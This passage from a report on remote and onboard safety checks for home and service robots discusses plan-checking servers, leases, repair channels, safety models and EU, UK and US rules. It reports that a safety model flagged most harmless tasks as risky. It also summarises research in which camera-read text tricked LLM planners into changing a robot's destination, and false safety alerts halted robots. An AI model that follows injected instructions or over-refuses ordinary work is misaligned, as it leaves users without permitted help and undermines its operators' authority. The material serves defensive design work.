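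*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes an enclave, a protected part of the processor, that checks whether a program's lease is still active when the program reads the time. If the enclave can't extend the lease, it shuts the program down. These leases last only seconds because they are meant to stop two copies of a program from running at once. A robot could use the same method with longer leases, but it would have to put the pan down before the program shut down.

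### A server that can refuse but not command

A veto-only server receives each plan and can only approve or refuse it. The planner runs on the robot, which doesn't accept plans, movement commands or software over its connection to the server. A plan goes ahead only if both the server and the robot's own check approve it.

An intruder who took over such a server could approve everything or stop the whole fleet, but couldn't order a robot to carry the pan into the nursery, and each robot's local check would still work.

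The intruder might still gain some influence by refusing plans selectively. If the planner proposed a new plan after each refusal, the intruder could reject the counter, the table and the sink until the robot offered to put the pan on the floor. The vendor could prevent most of this by having the robot ask its owner for instructions after two refusals.

Stopping a robot can itself cause harm, as when Waymo's stalled cars blocked emergency vehicles. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes an attack that stops robots without breaking into any system. The attacker plays a short false safety alert near the robot, and the robot's language model halts it, as it should if the alert were real. A filter that removed words such as "stop" would also keep the robot from responding to real warnings. With other defences, the robot was still disrupted because it waited or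 kept acknowledging the alert instead of halting.

A veto-only server would give an intruder similar power over a whole fleet. To limit the harm, the server should judge a task before it starts, so that a refusal doesn't leave the robot holding a hot pan. The robot also needs some actions that no server can veto. AuthGuard-R suggests authorising a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. For the stove-clearing robot, these actions should include putting a pan down on a heatproof surface.

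These exceptions don't help when the harm comes from not starting a task. If a robot normally brings a patient's medicine, a hijacked server could stop it, and the patient would need another way to get the medicine. The vendor also has to choose whether the robot can act without the server's checks when the server is unreachable.

The veto-only server has no privacy advantage over other remote plan checkers, because it needs the same information about the kitchen.

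### A repair channel that the owner opens

A vendor may also want to log in to a robot to repair it. Yarbo's promised opt-in channel suggests how to do this without a permanent tunnel:

1. The owner presses a button on the robot, which creates a single-use key. The key works only for this robot and expires after two hours.
2. The vendor's engineer uses the key to log in and read the robot's logs and settings. The motors stay off unless the owner, standing beside the robot, switches them on for a test.
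3. The robot records every command that the engineer sends.
4. The connection closes when the key expires or the owner presses the button again.

If each of 10,000 robots needed one two-hour repair a year, two or three channels would typically be open at once. An intruder who controlled the repair service for three days could reach about 82 robots during their repairs (10,000 × 3/365). With a permanent tunnel, the intruder could reach every online robot.

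AuthGuard-R offers a way to make the record trustworthy. Each entry includes a digest, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's digest. Changing an old entry would change every later digest. Someone could still replace the whole record, so the robot periodically sends its latest digest to an outside service for comparison. The owner and the vendor then wouldn't have to trust each other's copies.

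A fraudster could still get around the button by phoning owners, claiming to work for the vendor and persuading them to open the channel.

The repair channel can't also enforce safety checks, because the owner decides when to open it. A server that sends rules, leases or refusals needs a separate connection with far less power over the robot.

### Why safe-looking commands need a second check

AuthGuard-R, published in September 2026, illustrates the difference between safety and authorisation with a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot reads a notice through its camera that the station is closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The new route is just as safe, so it passes a safety check, but nobody with authority has changed the destination.

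The operator's signed mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. The gate compares each action with this mission and also tracks where each piece of information came from. The planner can use text from the camera to understand its surroundings, but that text can't change the destination. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

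The researchers tried to trick two planning models with false instructions of this kind, in 120 trials each. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 trials and the open-weight Qwen2.5 7B in 86. The gate rejected all 109 of the resulting actions.

That perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the researchers counted a planner as tricked only if it changed something that the signed mission protects, and the gate rejects exactly those changes. The trials were also small, with ten attempts for each combination of model, attack method and attack type, and they involved no robot or simulator. To check whether the gate blocks useful work, the researchers tested only seven legitimate actions.

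The difference between the models suggests that a robot shouldn't rely on its planner to reject unauthorised instructions. This matters particularly for a local robot whose computer can run only a small model, although two models are too few to show that smaller ones are generally easier to trick.

This kind of authorisation would also help against a hijacked server. If only the owner's key could authorise a task, an intruder on the vendor's server couldn't make the robot carry the pan out of the front door. But a malicious owner could use the key to authorise the same task, and the researchers don't claim to protect against malicious operators. AuthGuard-R can require several people to approve risky actions, such as disabling a safety interlock. In a private home, someone other than the owner would have to hold one of the keys.

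### Why these designs need a hardware anchor

Leases, signed rules and vetoes all depend on code in the robot that an owner with root access might replace. They therefore need protection in hardware that the owner can't reprogram, either secure boot or a locked chip between the computer and the motors.

*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that current devices, including some Android phones, can prove to a remote computer which system they started. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a small wheeled robot used a security chip to prove its identity before joining a fleet, which added only 314 ms to its startup. That proof establishes which robot is connecting, but the server also needs proof that the owner hasn't altered the robot's software.

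An owner could still bypass the chip by wiring the motors to another computer. That takes more skill than editing a file, and the owner would also need software that can control the robot.

### Who should run the server?

The vendor is the obvious candidate to run the safety server, because it knows the robot best and can repair mistakes in the rules. But it may be tempted to use the server for commercial purposes, such as disabling robots that use cheaper spare parts. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the server may disappear with it, as Embodied's did.

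An independent body could keep the server running after a vendor closed and would have less reason to misuse it. But it would need steady funding and detailed knowledge of many kinds of robot. If it ran the server for several vendors, a single break-in could affect all their fleets. Such a body seems best suited to publishing signed rules, which change rarely and require no information about people's homes.

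A hospital or warehouse could run its own server. This would keep pictures inside the building, and the server could restrain an employee who has root access to a robot but not to the server. It couldn't restrain the organisation itself. In a private home, the owner would control both the robot and the server that checks it.

Several parties could also share control of the rules. Suppose the vendor, an independent body and the owner's organisation each hold a key, and any change to the rules needs signatures from two of them. None of them could loosen the rules alone, and if the vendor went bankrupt, the other two could still update the rules. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least two being stolen that year would be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

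This works for rules because people have time to review each change. But a server that renews 10,000 leases every 10 minutes has to sign them automatically, so an intruder who controlled the signing programs could misuse them without anyone noticing at first.

### Can a safety model fit on the robot?

A robot needs the server less if it can run more of the checks itself. RoboGuard relied on GPT-4o, but Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, could help produce models specialised in safety.

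*EMBGuard* trains two small safety models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of a picture and a proposed action. Some pairs differ from each other in only one detail, such as whether a power strip is under the plant the robot is about to water. This teaches the models to recognise dangerous combinations instead of treating every power strip as a hazard.

The researchers then tested the models on 329 real photographs. The last column covers only the dangerous cases that each model recognised.

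| Model | Correctly judged whether the action was risky | Correctly identified the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 51.6% | 7.4% |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 54.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 29.3% |

The small models score close to the large ones in the first column, but none of the scores is good. About half the cases were harmless, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. People judged 85.6% of a smaller sample correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky, so a robot that relied on it would refuse a lot of ordinary housework.

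Going by these results, a vendor gains little by sending pictures to a large model for a yes-or-no verdict. But newer models may do better, and the large models were already clearly better at identifying the hazard.

That advantage matters when the robot has to decide what to do next. In a further test, planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time when given the correct hazard and type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. A robot could therefore use a small onboard model to decide when to pause, then a larger one on the server to identify the danger.

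The small models took 0.54 and 0.72 seconds per check on a workstation graphics card. They would probably take longer on a robot's own computer, but a plan check usually isn't urgent. The researchers haven't tested them on a physical robot, and Lu and colleagues haven't tested HomeGuard on one either. Lu and colleagues report that HomeGuard identifies risks as well as proprietary models do, but it covers only stationary hazards, so it wouldn't be enough to protect a child running through the kitchen.

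EMBGuard's models assess actions described in words, so they can't check the continuous movements of a VLA. *RedVLA* (2026) presents a small guard for this purpose. It monitors the internal signals of the VLA π0, calculates a risk score at every step and can stop the robot before it does something unsafe. Its developers trained it on safe runs and on runs they deliberately made unsafe. Because the guard needs the VLA's internal signals, it makes sense to run both on the same computer.

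### How the five designs compare

The table assumes that the vendor runs the server and that the robot has no hardware anchor. If it had one, an owner with root access would also have to defeat or bypass the anchor chip.

| Design | Who can remove the check? | What happens offline? | What does the vendor see? | What could an intruder on the server do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on the robot, judgement on the server | An owner with root access | The limits still apply, and the robot does only simple tasks | Plans, with a map or pictures of the room | Approve harmful plans that stay within the physical limits |
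| Signed rules | An owner with root access | The robot follows the last rules it received | When the robot downloads rules, plus a map if the server writes rules for each room | Withhold new rules, but not loosen them without the signing key |
| Lease | An owner with root access | The robot works until the lease expires | When the robot is online, and its internet address | Stop the fleet as leases expire, or renew leases for banned owners |
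| Veto-only server | An owner with root access | The robot refuses new tasks if it fails closed, or relies on its local check if it fails open | Every plan, with a map or pictures of the room | Stop the fleet, or approve any plan that passes the local check |
| Repair channel | Nobody needs to, because it doesn't restrain the owner | The robot works normally, but the vendor can't repair it remotely | Logs and settings during a repair | Reach robots while their owners have the channel open |

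## What do laws and standards say about remote control of robots?

No law or standard discussed here requires vendors to run a robot's safety check on their own servers. Several limit what a remote connection may do, and European machinery law comes close to requiring such a connection for some robots. Some of these rules had not fully taken effect by December 2026.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

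From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will set the safety requirements for new machines sold in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The regulation covers most industrial robots but excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. It doesn't define "household appliance", so it's unclear whether the exclusion applies to a stove-clearing robot sold to families. A version built for restaurants would be covered.

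The manufacturer must identify the software that the robot's legal compliance depends on and protect it adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The robot must also collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. If the robot needs its plan checker to comply, these duties cover the checker. The wording makes no exception for owners, so a manufacturer would struggle to defend a robot whose checker anyone could delete with a default password. But the manufacturer could meet the requirement with secure boot and no server.

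The regulation also requires the manufacturer to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. An operator is anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine, which would include an owner who edits a plan checker's safety rules.

Connecting a remote device to the robot must not create a hazard, and the control system must withstand foreseeable attacks by third parties. Robot fleets have already been hijacked, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an attack on its server was unforeseeable. It would therefore be difficult to justify a robot that obeyed every command from the server, even dangerous ones.

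The regulation is more specific about a lost network connection. The robot must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and its protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". The restaurant robot therefore must not let go of a hot pan when the internet fails. If its remote plan check counts as a protective device, the robot also must not keep working without it. It would have to stop safely or switch to an equally effective check on board. The regulation doesn't settle whether a program that judges plans is a protective device, but it defines the term broadly as any device, other than a physical guard, that reduces a risk.

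An autonomous mobile robot must perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone gives it orders remotely. It must also either work in a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. A vendor can add a remote check of the robot's plans, but it can't move collision avoidance to its server.

The same chapter comes closest to requiring a tether. An autonomous mobile machine must have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that lets a responsible person monitor it remotely. If this function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate, much like a robot whose lease has expired. But the regulation doesn't require the connection to go through the vendor or the internet, so the supervisor could be a warehouse employee on the local network.

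The supervisor may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. Yarbo's tunnel gave far more control than this. Steering a robot from a distance requires a remote-control system, which must respond only to the intended control unit and affect only the intended machine. Yarbo's mowers and Shark's vacuums accepted commands sent with another robot's credentials, so they would not have met this requirement if the regulation had applied to them. A remote-controlled machine must also stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time.

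Some record-keeping duties conflict with privacy. For robots with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, the manufacturer has to make it possible to record how safety software reached its decisions and keep those records for a year. Authorities may use them only to check compliance. A vendor of such a robot couldn't delete everything as soon as its server approved a plan, but it might be allowed to delete just the pictures, because the regulation doesn't require keeping every camera image.

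These duties fall mainly on whoever sells the robot. A business that alters a machine so much that it needs new protective devices can take on the manufacturer's duties, but the regulation exempts people who alter their own machines for personal use. An owner who deletes the plan checker at home may be liable if someone gets hurt, but faces little risk of penalties under machinery law before then.

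An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements for AI safety components in machines from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to machinery law. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires the European Commission to add them to the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements could cover both a small safety model on the robot and a large one on a server. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

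### What the Cyber Resilience Act means for a tunnel or a tether

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), or Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, so they don't yet prohibit a hidden tunnel. Since August 2025, an older EU rule has required internet-connected radio equipment to have some protection for personal data.

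The act regulates the server but neither requires nor forbids a tether. Springlex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) reproduces the definition of a product, which includes its "remote data processing solutions". These are services that the manufacturer designs or commissions, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A vendor's own plan-check server would probably qualify. A language model rented from another company might not, though the vendor would still have to consider the risks of relying on it.

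Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) lists the ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws and the duty to make products secure by default. *Essential cybersecurity requirements*, a summary of the same annex, adds that manufacturers must keep communication channels to a minimum. The table shows how the main duties apply to a hidden tunnel like the Go1's or Yarbo's, and to a safety tether that the vendor has disclosed.

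| Duty | Hidden tunnel with a shared password | Disclosed safety tether |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no product with known exploitable flaws | The vendor couldn't sell the robot once it knew that others could use the password | The vendor has to fix known flaws in the server as well as the robot |
| Prevent unauthorised access | One password opens every robot | The server has to check which robots each sender may command |
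| Process only necessary data | Occasional repairs don't justify permanent access to the cameras | The vendor has to justify pictures if a map would do |
| Keep communication channels to a minimum | A tunnel that is always open is hard to justify | The robot should accept approvals and refusals, but no remote logins |
| Provide security updates | An update that restores the shared password also restores the flaw | The vendor can install updates automatically, but must let the owner opt out |

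The right to opt out of automatic updates makes it harder for a vendor to use updates against owners. The vendor could still withhold the server's approval from robots with outdated software, provided it had told buyers that it would do so.

The act's protection against tampering is also poorly suited to enforcing safety. As worded in *Cyber Resilience Act Annex 1*, it requires manufacturers to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This covers a stranger who deletes the plan checker, but not an owner who does so deliberately. A vendor can still lock the checker and comply, because the act doesn't entitle owners to change whatever they like, but the legal case for locking out the owner has to come from machinery law.

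The duty to report exploited flaws has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users.

Makris's demonstration on a Yarbo mower wouldn't have triggered this duty, because the owner had agreed to it and nobody acted maliciously. But Unitree said hackers had used a stolen Go1 key in an attack, and it would probably have had to report that attack if the duty had applied in 2025.

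### May a vendor process video from someone's home?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a vendor receives pictures of people it could identify, and the UK has a very similar law. Families who film themselves for private purposes are exempt, but the company that processes the footage is not, so it needs a legal basis. Three seem plausible for a safety check.

One is the contract with the customer. A vendor that has sold a robot with a remote safety check can argue that it needs pictures to provide the check. But this justifies only the pictures it needs, and a visiting child has no contract with the vendor.

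Another is consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw at any time. An owner who planned to misuse the robot could withdraw consent, so relying on it to restrain owners has the same weakness as Yarbo's opt-in tunnel.

The remaining basis is legitimate interests. A vendor may process personal data without consent if this is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing burns, and the interests of the people in the pictures don't outweigh that purpose. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests. Legitimate interests is probably the best basis for a check that protects everyone in the kitchen, even from the owner. However, people can object, and the vendor then has to stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

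None of the three gives a vendor unlimited access to the cameras. If a labelled map or a cropped picture of the burner reveals the same danger, continuous video isn't necessary. A picture of a medicine packet may reveal information about someone's health, and the vendor needs an additional justification for handling that information, often explicit consent. A vendor that also wanted to train its models on the pictures, as iRobot did with pictures from its test vacuums, would have to justify that purpose separately.

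### Default passwords in the UK and California

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer products since 29 April 2024. Any password on a connected product must be unique to that product or chosen by the user. The manufacturer must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. Enabot publishes a date of this kind for security updates to its home robots.

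The United States has no general federal equivalent for consumer devices, but California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, a unique password counts as reasonable. So does making the user set up a new login before first use.

One root password for a whole fleet, like Yarbo's, is hard to reconcile with either law. But neither law forbids a remote-access tunnel or gives the owner a right to the root password. Yarbo's plan to give each robot its own root password and not share it with the owner therefore seems compatible with both.

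### American restrictions on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list can't get the radio authorisation they need for import or sale. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a government determination that hostile actors could use data from such robots to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots".

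The definition of advanced robotic devices in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with their docking station and have sensors, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and control software that runs "either locally or remotely". It excludes drones, road vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. A fully local robot with a Wi-Fi chip is covered, as is a cloud-tethered one. The rule depends on where a robot is made and whether it can connect to a network, so it doesn't favour running safety checks locally or in the cloud.

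The listing also covers robot vacuums and lawnmowers, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The article says the government cited an incident in which someone gained access to thousands of robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. That sounds like the DJI Romo case, but those vacuums were in 24 countries.

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that robot models authorised before the listing can stay on the market, although a new variant needs a new authorisation. The listing doesn't require manufacturers to remove hidden tunnels from previously authorised models, so a robot with one could remain on sale.

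Manufacturers can apply for an exemption. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that they have to disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan for moving production to the United States. The Swedish mower manufacturer Husqvarna received the first exemption for robots on 9 September. By late October, India's ANSCER Robotics and five more companies had also received exemptions, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Four of the five are American, but American companies can still need exemptions because a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. The government's security review may consider remote access, but the published requirements are mostly about ownership,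 suppliers and factories.

Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in early November the FCC first allowed a manufacturer to change the hardware of a previously authorised robot. Permanent rules for such products were still pending.

The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would make federal agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries. Robots that failed the review would be barred, and those not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (IANS, 2026). The act was still a bill when a House subcommittee discussed it in July, according to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (IANS, 2026). The House had also passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots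 as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). Neither bill, as these reports describe them, would set rules for tethers on American-made robots.

### What do robot standards require when communication fails?

Following a technical standard is usually voluntary, but it can help a manufacturer show that it has complied with the law. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long dealt with lost signals from wireless hand controls. If the signal fails while someone is controlling the robot manually, the robot must make a protective stop. It must not start moving again just because the signal has returned.

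Stopping isn't always safe for a service robot. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, therefore relies on a risk assessment to determine which state is safe for a particular machine. In 2025, ISO also began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance.

Industrial safety standards allow safety messages to cross an unreliable network. IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety communication between industrial machines, uses the "black channel" approach, in which designers assume that the network may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message. The sender adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message, and the receiver goes into a safe state if no valid message arrives in time. Protecting against deliberate attacks requires separate security measures.

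In principle, a safety function could use an ordinary internet link, but only if the robot stops when it no longer receives messages. A server could therefore keep sending permission to move, but it can't be the only source of an emergency stop command, because the robot would keep moving if that command got lost.

The time limit is also hard to choose. A robot moving at a brisk walking pace travels about 15 m before it detects a lost connection if it waits ten seconds for the next message. A short limit is safer for a moving robot, but it would cause frequent stops on a home internet connection, since even the fast local network in the tests by Zhong and colleagues sometimes missed its deadline.

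The check at the other end of the link also has to be reliable. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a robot's planner proposes one dangerous plan every 1,000 hours, and the checker misses 2.3% of them, the share of unsafe plans that got past RoboGuard in its developers' tests. A dangerous plan would then get through about once every 43,000 hours, which is 23 times the limit.

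This comparison is rough because the dangerous plans in the RoboGuard tests came from deliberate attacks, while the limit mainly concerns hardware failures. The standards handle software errors through rules on how engineers develop and test the code. Still, a plan checker based on a language model seems unlikely to qualify as a robot's certified safety function, whether it runs on the robot or on a server. The manufacturer would need simpler functions for that, such as limits on speed and force, and could use the plan checker as an extra layer.
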